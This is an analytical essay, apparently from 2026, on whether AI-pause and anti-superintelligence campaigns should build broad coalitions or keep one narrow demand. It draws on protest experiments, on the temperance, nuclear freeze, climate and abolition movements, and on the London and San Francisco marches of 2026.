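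A few days earlier, someone had fired shots at the home of Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson. People had booed Gibson at a planning meeting when he said the data center he supported would bring 300 jobs over three years.

The man arrested over the petrol bomb had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server over the previous couple of years. That doesn't make him a representative of PauseAI, and neither the messages nor his essays on existential risk establish his motive. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Prominent people in AI safety, including some of Altman's harshest critics, also condemned the attack.

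Some people on Reddit and Instagram were delighted. They joked about cocktails, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. These comments are a very poor sample of public opinion, since people who quietly disapproved didn't post. But they could still make an OpenAI employee who reads them feel unsafe, or lead her to decide that she wants nothing to do with anyone who protests against AI.

Advocates' language has also caused trouble. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced from a podcast on which he called burning down the country's AI labs the "proper reaction" to the race between them. The center distanced itself from the connotation of such statements. According to Transformer, Sherman regretted his language and said he had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut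 the work down once it learned of the danger.

Sherman's main concern is extinction, and the man arrested in San Francisco had also written about extinction. So a campaign can't avoid extreme rhetoric, or association with violence, just by keeping its message narrow. Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone might find violence easier to justify than someone who is angry about an electricity bill, though local disputes can also lead to violence, as with the shots in Indianapolis. Transformer argues that organizing might prevent some attacks by giving angry people something else to do, and points out that decades of climate activism produced little violence against oil executives.

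### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

A movement's violent or extreme members might make the whole movement look unreasonable, including its moderate groups, or they might make those groups look reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. They varied whether the other group was radical and kept everything about the moderate group the same. They also distinguished radical tactics, such as destroying property, from a radical agenda.

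Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, but not when it only had a radical agenda. The moderates seemed less radical next to people who destroyed things, so participants identified with them more, which increased their support. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. After Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted London's main ring road in November 2022, people who had become more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of the moderate Friends of the Earth.

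This result may encourage moderate AI campaigners, but there are two problems with applying it to technical allies. The first is that the participants were members of the public whom nobody was threatening. An engineer who works for Altman is much closer to being a target and may well react differently from someone reading about a stranger's laboratory.

The other problem is that, according to Leicht, radicals can help moderates only if people see the two as clearly distinct and can't link them. The experiments ensured this by describing two separate groups. PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race are different organizations, but probably few senators could tell them apart. Leicht thinks shared funders make the separation even harder. He also mentions that AI safety's reputation suffered in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major AI safety donor, collapsed, although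 that scandal had nothing to do with AI.

PauseAI's condemnation and the Center for AI Safety's quick break with Sherman probably helped people see a difference. A big-tent coalition makes this harder because it exists to have the groups appear together. Engineers can tell the groups apart more easily than the general public, since many of them have followed the arguments for years. Leicht's condition may therefore be easier to meet with technical allies than with politicians.

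### How much is there to lose?

A supporter of broad coalitions could reply that technical allies aren't worth much effort. There are few of them, and their salaries come from the companies that campaigners want to restrain. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July statement, so most signers weren't defying their employers. Many signers also own shares in those employers, and rules that slow every developer at once could protect the companies already ahead. They might therefore support building tools for a slowdown for years but never support using them.

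The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't stop everyone from acting on their concerns. According to akrolsmir, 267 of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day did so anonymously, so presumably some of them thought that signing publicly could harm them. But Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that his company might be contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely, and Coxon signed a cautious statement in July and resigned in September.

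Whether the small number of technical allies matters depends on what a coalition demands. More than five times as many people signed the statement as marched in the record San Francisco protest in March, where organizers appealed directly to Anthropic's employees. But a single large union has far more members than the statement had signers, so technical allies can't supply the votes for a data-center moratorium or a law on job losses. An international pause, however, would need a way to verify that no one is secretly training a more capable model, and a coalition can't design one without technical experts.

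Nobody appears to have measured a loss of technical allies. Events in 2026 suggest that any loss so far has been modest, because lab employees signed the statement more than three months after the attacks and ten days after the protests in 42 states. The Decoder reports that the youth group Encode helped organize the statement. Encode had signed the broad coalition letter against the moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier, and more than a thousand engineers, researchers and executives still signed the statement.

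More people might have signed in a calmer year. The signers also kept their distance by writing a separate statement in their own words, with a much milder request. One would expect this from people who support limits on AI but don't want to be part of an anti-AI movement. Masley similarly rejects the claims about water but still wants governments to regulate frontier AI, and he thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy.

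## What happened when earlier movements widened or narrowed their aims?

The AI coalitions of 2026 are too young to show how broad aims affect a movement over ten or twenty years. Older movements have that longer history, and researchers have tested parts of the question in experiments. This section starts with the experiments because they are easier to interpret.

### How do politicians react to a crowd with several demands?

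For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave showed invented television news reports to 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers, in spring 2015. Each politician watched two one-minute reports about a demonstration for better treatment of asylum seekers. The researchers varied the size of the march, whether it was peaceful, whether the marchers planned to come back, who they were, and whether they agreed with each other. In the united version, all the marchers wanted a clearer and more humane asylum policy, while in the divided version some were marching for peace in Syria instead. The politicians then used scales from 0 to 10 to answer how much the issue mattered to them, how far they agreed with the marchers, and whether they would act on it.

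| Change in the news report | Importance | Agreement | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message instead of several | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| More than 5,000 marchers instead of 500 | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| Peaceful instead of violent | no clear effect | +0.38 | no clear effect |
| More protests planned | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

These effects are small compared with the effect of the politicians' existing opinions. On the agreement scale, the model predicts a score of 8.6 for the most sympathetic kind of politician and 2.4 for the least sympathetic.

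Wouters and Walgrave chose peace in Syria as the second demand because no Belgian politician would object to it. The divided march therefore lost influence because politicians found it harder to tell what the crowd wanted, not because it asked for something unpopular. If American legislators react the same way, a senator who favors both cheaper electricity and audits of frontier models might still do less for a crowd that asks for both than for a crowd that asks for only one.

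Suppose the asylum marchers had grown from 500 to 5,000 by inviting people who cared about Syria. Adding the effects of the larger size and the mixed demands gives a change of +0.07 in importance, −0.07 in agreement and +0.09 in willingness to act, so the larger march would have achieved about as much as the small, united one. This assumes that the two effects can be added together, and the reports also described the large march as bigger than expected, which may have helped it. Varying who marched (mainly asylum seekers, or a wide range of associations that included Belgians) made no significant difference, so the harm came from the mixed demands and not from who was marching.

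Evidence from real protests is similar. *Loud and Clear* (Fassiotto and Soule, 2017) found that American women's protests from 1961 to 1995 were more likely to affect congressional attention if they had a clear, focused message. But this wasn't an experiment, and groups that can agree on a message may also be better organized or be asking for easier things. Congressional attention also doesn't necessarily lead to a law.

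The sociologist Dan Wang and Alessandro Piazza found that protests against nuclear energy won the most concessions when they voiced a single grievance, according to *Successful Protests Require Diversity and Focus* (Chupaska, 2020). In another study, Wang and two colleagues found that when movements become too broad, their groups tend to splinter and take up causes far from the original one, which divides them further. Wang's example is the 2017 Women's March, a protest about women's rights that soon divided after climate activists and others joined.

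He was more hopeful in June 2020 about the protests after the murder of George Floyd, which drew very diverse participants and focused on one subject, police violence. They became some of the largest protests in American history. But the main federal policing bill died in the Senate, and in 2021 voters in Minneapolis, where Floyd was killed, rejected a plan to replace their police department. Focus may help a protest, but it doesn't guarantee success.

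### Can extra policies make a bill more popular?

A mixture of demands that weakens a protest could still make a bill more popular. Legislators watching a march have to guess what the marchers want, but voters reading about a bill can see what it contains, and each may find something in it to like.

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, surveyed 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019 to test whether adding economic and social policies made climate packages more popular. They showed people pairs of packages and asked which one they preferred. They randomized the contents so they could estimate how much each item changed a package's chance of being chosen. A job guarantee raised it by 12 percentage points, affordable housing by 11, unionized clean-energy jobs by 10, a $15 minimum wage by 9, free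 college by 8, government health insurance by 7 and retraining for fossil-fuel workers by 6.

Health insurance and free college made Republicans less likely to choose a package, while they seemed indifferent to affordable housing and the minimum wage. None of the seven items raised Republican support by a statistically significant amount. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show what Stokes and Mildenberger (2020) claimed in an essay a few months earlier, that adding economic and social policy expands support "even among Republicans". Cost mattered more than any of the extras. A package that added $55 a month to household energy bills was 21 points less popular than one that added $10.

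A later experiment found no gain at all. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, asked 2,521 Americans to rate four climate policies. One group saw the policies alone. The others saw each policy with an addition meant to appeal to liberals, conservatives or both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effects on average support were:

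- economic redistribution, such as higher taxes on the rich or a public health insurance option: 0.00;
- better roads, bridges and railways: −0.01, which is too small to distinguish from zero;
- social justice measures, such as a commission to monitor policies' effects on women and racial minorities: −0.05;
- a halt to new federal environmental regulations: −0.08.

The social justice measures lost conservatives without gaining liberals, and the halt to regulation lost liberals without gaining conservatives. Marshall and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to the part of a bundle they dislike than to the part they like.

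The two experiments set people different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Someone who opposes all climate policy but wants cheaper housing would choose a climate package with housing over one without it, and Bergquist and colleagues would count that as a gain. The same person could give both packages a low rating in the second experiment. Congress usually has to choose between passing a bill and doing nothing, which seems closer to the rating task. So there is some evidence that bundles win over voters, but it's weaker than the evidence that mixed messages make protests less persuasive.

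Sponsors also bundle policies to win over particular legislators, which can make sense even if the bundle gains no voters. Marshall and colleagues give the example of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which combined large investments in clean energy with provisions for oil and gas producers to get Senator Joe Manchin's vote.

### Two ways to fight alcohol

The American temperance movement allows an unusually good comparison because a broad organization and a narrow one both campaigned against alcohol.

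The Woman's Christian Temperance Union began in 1874, after groups of women prayed and sang outside saloons across the Midwest. Frances Willard became its president in 1879 and gave it the motto "Do Everything". She thought the union should work on drink, poverty and women's lack of power at home, because each made the others worse. According to the historian Ruth Bordin, by 1896 it had 39 departments, 25 of which dealt mainly with matters other than temperance. The Chicago branch ran day nurseries, a free clinic and a cheap restaurant.

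Willard's approach won a lot. By the early 1900s every state required schools to teach children about the dangers of alcohol. The union also helped persuade states to raise the age of consent, which had been 10 or 12 in many states. Willard called the vote a means of "home protection", which made suffrage respectable to religious women who wanted to vote against saloons but would never have joined a suffrage society. The union's New Zealand branch led the campaign that won women the vote there in 1893.

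Willard's alliances also caused conflict. She worked with the Knights of Labor, a large labor union, and allied her organization with the small Prohibition Party. The party alliance angered Republican members, and one of their leaders, Judith Ellen Foster, left with a breakaway group in 1889. Willard also courted white women in the South, and she told an interviewer that Black men who drank were a threat to women there. The journalist Ida B. Wells publicly accused her of giving cover to lynching. The organization took up many causes, but it still sacrificed one group of potential allies to please another. When Willard died in 1898, only a handful of states banned alcohol.

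The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, asked politicians only to vote against the liquor trade. It backed both Republicans and Democrats, including some who drank. Protestant churches supplied its money and volunteers, but a paid staff made the decisions, so new recruits had little chance to change its purpose. In 1905 it turned against Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, because he had weakened a bill that let neighborhoods vote to close saloons. Herrick lost to a Democrat while the other Republicans running statewide won, which gave politicians good reason to believe the League's later threats.

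The Anti-Saloon League sought alcohol bans first in towns and counties, then in whole states, and in 1913 it called for a national prohibition amendment. Congress approved one in December 1917, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919.

The League's victory depended partly on things it hadn't done itself, so it isn't clear evidence that a narrow approach works better than a broad one. Willard's union had been organizing for 20 years before the League existed, and many voters of the 1910s had sat through the union's temperance lessons as children. A new federal income tax reduced the government's dependence on alcohol taxes. The First World War then turned many Americans against German-American brewers and made saving grain seem patriotic.

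The League's amendment also left a key term undefined. It banned "intoxicating liquors", and many supporters assumed they could go on drinking beer and light wine, but the enforcement law banned nearly every drink with 0.5% alcohol or more. Support weakened over the next decade, while the League's leaders argued about whether to spend money on enforcement or education. The country repealed the amendment, the League's main cause, in 1933. Some of the union's side causes lasted longer, including votes for women and higher state ages of consent.

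The union narrowed its work after Willard's death to concentrate more on prohibition. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield puts its membership at roughly 140,000 in 1891, 160,000 in 1901 and 345,000 in 1921. It evidently didn't need the "Do Everything" policy to keep recruiting, although prohibition was also becoming more popular in those years.

### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze had an even simpler demand. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could support this without understanding missile accuracy or agreeing about disarmament, communism or Ronald Reagan. The freeze is probably the closest precedent for an AI pause, because it would have stopped further development without removing existing weapons, and it depended on a rival doing the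 same.

It became enormously popular. About a million people came to a disarmament rally in New York on 12 June 1982. That year voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums on the freeze approved it. And then Congress turned it into something much weaker:

1. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution that asked the two governments to decide when and how to achieve a freeze, which left the timing open.
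2. In August, the House of Representatives chose a substitute closer to Reagan's position by 204 votes to 202.
3. In May 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but only after weeks of amendments. One of them would have ended the freeze if the two countries failed to agree on arms reductions within a reasonable time.
4. Later that month, the House voted to fund the MX missile, a new weapon of exactly the kind that a freeze would have stopped.
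5. In October, the Senate set its own version aside by 58 to 40.

Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the nuclear freeze and lost 49 states. The freeze campaign shrank quickly and merged with an older peace group in 1987. David Meyer, who wrote a history of the movement, argues that mainstream politicians absorbed it by treating the freeze as a general endorsement of arms control. Reagan also offered the public a different response to the fear of nuclear war when he proposed a missile shield in March 1983.

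Politicians weakened the nuclear freeze demand by changing its timing and adding conditions, even though nobody had added other causes to it, such as jobs or health care. So a narrow demand can keep other causes out without stopping politicians from weakening the demand. The League faced the same danger in Ohio and responded by helping to remove the governor. The freeze campaign had far more people in the streets than the League did, but a member of Congress could vote for the freeze and the MX missile in the same month and suffer little for it.

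The campaign had some success. Congress later limited the number of MX missiles, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for pushing Reagan toward negotiation, while others give more to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

British abolitionists suffered a similar dilution and recovered from it. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that their campaign should give AI campaigners hope because it succeeded even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and very costly to abolish. The committee that formed in 1787 attacked only the slave trade because its members thought they had a better chance of ending that than slavery itself. In 1792, after hundreds of petitions, the House of Commons voted to abolish the trade, but only after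 the minister Henry Dundas had inserted the word "gradually". British ships kept trading in slaves until Parliament banned the trade outright in 1807. Ending slavery itself in most of the empire took about three more decades. Transformer points out that this would be too slow for people who expect dangerous AI soon.

### What did climate campaigners gain by widening?

American climate campaigners tried a fairly narrow approach and then a very broad one within about ten years. In 2009, environmental groups and large companies supported a bill to limit carbon emissions and let firms trade permits. It passed the House by 219 to 212 and died in the Senate the next year. In 2019, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey proposed the Green New Deal, a resolution that combined climate goals with guaranteed jobs, health care and housing.

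It's hard to tell how much widening its aims helped the climate movement recruit. In 2014 unions, churches and neighborhood groups helped bring more than 300,000 people to a climate march in New York, and a large march in Washington in 2017 had the slogan "climate, jobs and justice". But the school strikes of September 2019, which mostly asked governments to follow climate science, attracted millions of people worldwide. Bergquist and colleagues found that adding health insurance and free college to climate packages raised support more among Black and Hispanic Americans than among white Americans. Wider aims may therefore reach people environmental groups had mostly failed to recruit, though choosing a package in a survey is much easier than joining a campaign.

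The climate movement's wider aims can't be the original cause of the partisan divide over global warming. In the late 1990s Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. By 2008, ten years before the Green New Deal, the gap was more than 30 points.

But the Green New Deal did become partisan very fast. Leah Stokes, who co-wrote the bundling experiment, wrote that its sponsors had "a really popular idea", according to Common Dreams (2020). In December 2018, when few people had heard of the plan, Abel Gustafson and colleagues described it to voters without naming any politicians, and 64% of Republicans supported it. By April 2019, after months of criticism, especially on Fox News, 44% did. Experiments on bundles leave out this stage, in which opponents focus on the least popular item.

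A movement can also lose its independence when one party adopts its cause. Chupaska describes how the protests against the Iraq War faded after opposition to the war became a major part of the Democratic platform in 2008. Climate campaigners kept protesting, but their largest legislative victory, the Inflation Reduction Act, passed without any Republican votes. It included about $370 billion for energy and climate, higher tax credits for companies that paid good wages, and cheaper prescription drugs, but no job guarantee. Three years later, a Republican Congress ended or cut back many of its clean-energy credits in a budget law. The Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the same bill.

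Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that the climate movement benefits from its variety. Some groups try to change how everybody thinks about the climate, while others make specific demands, such as home insulation or a change in an energy company's policy. The writer Erik Hoel thinks AI campaigners should copy the movement's "panic, lobbying, and outrage". He argues that activism was the right response to climate change in 1970, even though nobody had a foolproof plan for solving it.

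Leicht, by contrast, expects a popular movement to make misguided proposals, and the environmental movement offers at least one good example. Many environmental groups opposed nuclear power for decades, and Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023 while still burning coal. Those groups were sincerely worried about accidents and waste, but their success made it harder to cut emissions.

Campaigners who learned their politics in the environmental movement disagree about how broad an alliance to build. Minh Nguyen fears a broad one, while Felix de Simone, who began his career in environmental policy, is building one at PauseAI US. De Simone told Transformer that climate campaigners learned not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. But he also wants to avoid a partisan divide like the one over climate "at all costs".

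Rogers and Leicht may disagree less about the climate than about AI. Rogers says the climate movement holds together despite its variety because its members share the goal of slowing and reversing global warming, and she wonders whether people worried about AI could ever agree on a goal. Global temperature gives climate groups a common measure, as road deaths do in Leicht's comparison. A climate group that moves from pipelines to heat pumps can keep using that measure, while an AI coalition that moves from data centers to model audits has nothing comparable to use.

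### Seattle and what came after

In late November 1999, 40,000 or more people went to Seattle to protest a meeting of the World Trade Organization. Union members worried about jobs marched near environmentalists dressed as sea turtles, and one famous sign read "Teamsters and Turtles, Together at Last". Activists blocked the streets, and the organization canceled its opening ceremony. The trade talks collapsed a few days later, though probably more because of disagreements between rich and poor countries than because of the protests.

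Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy studied the coalitions behind these protests in *Coalitions of Contention* (2006). They distinguish event coalitions, which organizations form for one protest or lobbying campaign, from enduring coalitions, in which organizations choose to work together over a long period. Partners in an event coalition need to agree on only a few things, such as the date, the route and which tactics they will tolerate. Members of an enduring coalition also have to commit money or staff, agree on how to make decisions and handle disputes, and trust each other to keep promises after the event.

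The Seattle alliance was divided over tactics even on the day of the march, when union marshals steered most of their marchers away from the blockades. Less than two years later, the Teamsters lobbied for oil drilling in an Alaskan wildlife refuge because it would create jobs, and environmental groups fought to stop it. Marching together against a trade organization had never committed the two sides to agree about oil.

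Two of the partners, the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club, did form a lasting organization, the BlueGreen Alliance, in 2006. It had its own staff and a program on jobs and clean energy. It was much smaller than the crowd in Seattle, and its commitments were far more specific.

By this distinction, the groups behind the October 2026 walkout for an AI freeze are so far an event coalition. Agreeing on a shared agenda will be harder. Construction unions could disagree with nurses and climate groups over data centers, much as the Teamsters disagreed with environmentalists over Alaska.

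### How much of this applies to AI?

The finding about mixed messages probably applies fairly well to AI protests, because politicians have to interpret what a crowd wants whatever it is protesting about. American politicians' opinions on AI seem less fixed than Belgian politicians' opinions on asylum were, so a protest might influence them more. The freeze campaign's experience suggests that politicians will respond to calls for a conditional pause by offering one with a vague start date, so it would help campaigners to decide in advance which version to reject.

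The Anti-Saloon League's method of winning local bans is harder for opponents of superintelligence to copy. A county that closed its saloons got some of the benefit at once, even if the next county kept its saloons open. Data-center opponents can also work town by town, but a town that bans superintelligence gains almost nothing while companies can build it elsewhere. The League also took 26 years to get its Prohibition amendment.

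Failure and reversal could also have more permanent consequences for AI campaigners than for earlier movements. Americans ended prohibition after 14 years and could have brought it back. If a ban on superintelligence lapsed after 14 years and the campaigners' fears turned out to be right, nobody would be able to restore it. Existential-risk campaigners therefore have a reason to care more than most movements about how long a victory lasts, and later majorities can undo one quickly, as they did with prohibition and the climate law.

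These cases are also very few, and it would be easy to choose others. Someone who favors narrow demands can cite the League and the abolitionists, while someone who favors broad ones can cite Willard's union or the 1963 March on Washington for Jobs and Freedom, which helped build support for the Civil Rights Act. Even if breadth made no difference and a coin toss decided which side each of 20 past movements seemed to support, there would be about a 99% chance that each side could cite at least five of them.

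For *The Strategy of Social Protest*, the sociologist William Gamson randomly sampled 53 American protest groups that began between 1800 and 1945, including many now forgotten. As Wouters and Walgrave note, he found that single-issue groups succeeded more often than groups with several issues. But single-issue groups often want less, and some of the multi-issue groups wanted to remove their opponents from power, which is much harder. Jack Goldstone later reanalyzed Gamson's data and argued that a group's organization and tactics mattered little once he accounted for that difference in aims. He thought it mattered more whether the country was in a crisis.

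## Can a coalition have broad membership and one narrow demand?

Gamson sorted protest groups by how many issues they took up, not by their members' reasons for joining. A group can make one demand and still attract people who support it for very different reasons. Some existential-risk campaigners hope to attract as many people as a big-tent coalition this way without losing their original demand.

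In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a short page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a coalition to ban superintelligence that accepts anyone who shares that goal. They ask members not to attach any other issue to the coalition.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares ask of their allies

Yudkowsky and Soares are answering people who want a simpler message. These people suggest that campaigners take a strong stand against AI art or robotic weapons, and call themselves anti-AI instead of anti-superintelligence. There is something to be said for this, since most listeners can picture a robot with a gun more easily than a superintelligence. Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

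Their objection is that an anti-AI message shrinks the coalition, whoever is right about AI art. It turns away people who would support a ban on superintelligence but like self-driving cars or want their country's army to have drones. A purity test, under which the coalition refuses to work with anyone who has the wrong view of AI art, excludes people more openly. Packaging has a similar effect, because the coalition adopts positions on a list of issues and anyone who joins has to accept them all.

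Adding positions can quickly shrink a coalition. Suppose 1,000 people want to ban superintelligence, and each added position drives away 20% of those who remain. After four additions, about 410 people are left (1,000 × 0.8⁴). The added positions would also attract new people, so the coalition might still grow, but the newcomers would have joined because of those positions.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to the Cold War. Each side thought the other was a terrible threat, but both treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of threat from ideological defeat, so they could set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on nonproliferation while remaining enemies. Bernie Sanders made a similar point in September 2026, noting that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had reached a nuclear arms agreement despite their politics, according to Common Dreams' *'End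 the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

The comparison works better for governments than for campaign groups. Washington and Moscow each had an army and a foreign service to pursue their other aims, so a hotline took up almost none of their resources. When an artists' group with three employees helps organize a march about something else, it loses much of that week for its own work.

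Under the proposal, some members also give up more than others. Someone who mainly fears extinction gets a campaign about extinction, while an illustrator who mainly fears for her income has to set that issue aside and may have to campaign alongside people who like the software that is replacing her. A coalition that required members to reject AI art would have excluded Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who carried an AI-generated sign at a San Francisco march on 14 November 2026. The sign showed robot athletes representing ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini refusing to compete. Davis said current AI was extraordinary but the danger was still real, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

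Yudkowsky and Soares urge the illustrator to keep working on copyright separately, but offer her no help with it. In Alex McCoy's plan, by contrast, groups lend each other political power. Without such a trade, she has little reason to come unless she already worries about superintelligence. So this kind of coalition can easily include people who disagree about everything else, but it may struggle to attract people who dislike AI mainly for other reasons.

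### London, 28 February 2026

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug tried to bring both kinds of people together when they marched from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta and Google. Pull the Plug's founders, Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken, meant it to be a popular movement. Atkinson had edited stories for films, and Lurken had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Lurken told Transformer that both sides of the old dispute between AI ethics and AI safety had good points, and that nobody had to set the two against each other.

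The march did have a narrow demand. In its invitation, PauseAI called on the chief executive of every AI company to publicly support a "pause in principle". Each would promise to pause if all the others paused at the same time and independent auditors checked that companies and countries were following an international treaty.

But the invitation listed this as PauseAI's demand, and PauseAI's partners had their own. A press release by PauseAI (2026) described Pull the Plug as concerned with the harms of current AI products and with democratic oversight, and a third partner, Assemble, as a champion of citizens' assemblies. In the same release, Pull the Plug's spokesperson complained that politicians were giving AI the power to hurt children and that the public had no say, but didn't mention a pause.

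The speeches were similarly mixed. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the crowd outside Google DeepMind that they disagreed about a lot but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". His colleague Irina Tavera talked about autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the tech giants with their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" each time.

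One of the marchers was Phil Hazelden, a programmer who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI. He estimated that half the placards were from PauseAI, with slogans such as "if you can't steer, don't race", and a third were from Pull the Plug. He happily chanted "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but did not join in with "Stop the slop!" or "Techbros, back in the basement!"

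Afterwards the marchers sat at about a dozen tables to discuss their fears about AI and what to do about them. Three of the six people at Hazelden's table were mostly worried about extinction. The person who reported back for them mentioned extinction first and then a long list of other things. At another table, everyone reportedly agreed that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. This is what one would expect when people with different concerns look for something they all accept, since almost nobody objects to hiding a button.

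Organizers and journalists described the event's size and message differently. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Transformer described the mixture of motives as both a challenge and an opportunity, and its reporter heard a lot about data centers and water. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claims that thousands marched, which doesn't fit any other count, and says the message was closely aligned with Extinction Rebellion's three demands.

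The Extinction Rebellion article includes a small example of how a message can drift. A passer-by asked the writer, a volunteer at the march, what she feared most about AI. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but those seemed hard to explain to a stranger in the street, so she talked about the energy and water that data centers use. She reports asking for a pause, but she never says in the article that AI could cause human extinction.

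### Was it a success?

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, considered the march a great success in bringing together two camps that had long been opposed. Transformer reported that PauseAI UK's previous protest, in summer 2025, drew only a few dozen people.

According to Understanding AI, Hazelden thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that the event felt like a generic left-wing protest against big tech. He still liked PauseAI and thought it had done nothing wrong, but he said he probably wouldn't attend another march it organized with a group he disliked.

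A volunteer who had quit AI research to work full-time for PauseAI replied that the march was meant mainly for the public, journalists and politicians, not for people like Hazelden. He wanted more joint protests because turnout had risen and the message had been diluted only a little. He also thought that worrying about humans losing power could lead people to worry about existential risk.

Hazelden and the volunteer were partly measuring different things, since the volunteer was counting people and Hazelden was asking what his attendance had supported. Hazelden said he would feel better about going if journalists covered the march as a protest about extinction. A count of how journalists described the demand would have been useful to both of them, but nobody seems to have published one.

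A politician also could not tell from the turnout of 300 how many Londoners would march for a pause. Miller said the two main groups, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, had equal numbers there, while another marcher guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. Those estimates imply that between 75 and 150 people came through PauseAI, though Miller thought 150 was a bit low because many people were there for both groups.

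### San Francisco, 21 March 2026

Three weeks later, Michaël Trazzi's group Stop the AI Race led about 200 people past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its demand, almost the same as PauseAI's in London, was that each company's chief executive commit to pausing frontier development if every other major developer credibly did so.

Trazzi, however, wanted a request that the companies' leaders and employees could support, especially people who had joined Anthropic because they believed it would develop AI responsibly. "We didn't try to have the largest anti-AI protest possible," he told Understanding AI. The campaign also left out the technical details of how a pause would work, which would have given supporters something to argue about.

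Trazzi had learned this from a hunger strike. In September 2025, he and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind's London office for two and a half weeks, asking Google to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. Trazzi said support from Google employees was crucial. Both men ended their strikes for health reasons. In January 2026, a journalist at Davos asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies took part, and he answered, "I think so."

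Trazzi counts that answer as a result of the hunger strike, while PauseAI counts it as the first success of its own two-year campaign for a pause in principle. Both may deserve some credit. But Hassabis gave the answer before either march, so it can't show which kind of march works better.

A later statement from Anthropic came closer to what the San Francisco marchers wanted. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a post by the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, which expects that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a prediction rather than a commitment, and it depends on verification systems that don't exist yet. There is no evidence that the marchers prompted the statement. *Stop AI Race* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that, as of July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had directly responded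 to their demand.

Most of the San Francisco marchers feared an AI takeover, so their motives were much more uniform than the London crowd's. According to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, by one of the speakers, virtually all of them seemed to be there because they knew someone else who was going, despite the organizers' work on leaflets and publicity. The march shows that a narrow demand can bring out about 200 people who already agree with each other, but not that the same demand would attract nurses or illustrators.

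### Why two marches can't settle it

The formal demands in London and San Francisco were nearly identical, so they don't explain why London seemed to have the numbers and San Francisco the focus. The events must have felt different for some other reason, such as the partners, the speakers or the city. Many people in San Francisco work in AI. London's march also took place in a week when journalists covering AI were mostly focused on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The most detailed complaint about the London march comes from one man, who was at his first protest.

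Stop the AI Race has held more marches since then, and other groups have also protested in San Francisco, so it is possible to compare events in the same city.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Turnout in San Francisco | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Saturday | About 200 | Companies commit to a conditional pause |
| 11 July | Saturday | From just over 200 to about 400 | The same |
| 17 September | Thursday | About two dozen | A pause, and a treaty to limit advanced AI |
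| 20 October | Tuesday | About two dozen | A freeze on AI development |
| 14 November | Saturday | About 150 | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence |
| 19 November | Thursday | About 90 | A global ban on AI that improves itself |

Turnout seems to depend more on the day of the week than on the demand. Irreplaceable's October walkout had the broadest list of partners, but it drew about as many people in San Francisco as the September march, which was also on a working day. Six events are too few to prove anything, but they show no sign that a broader alliance increases turnout in San Francisco.

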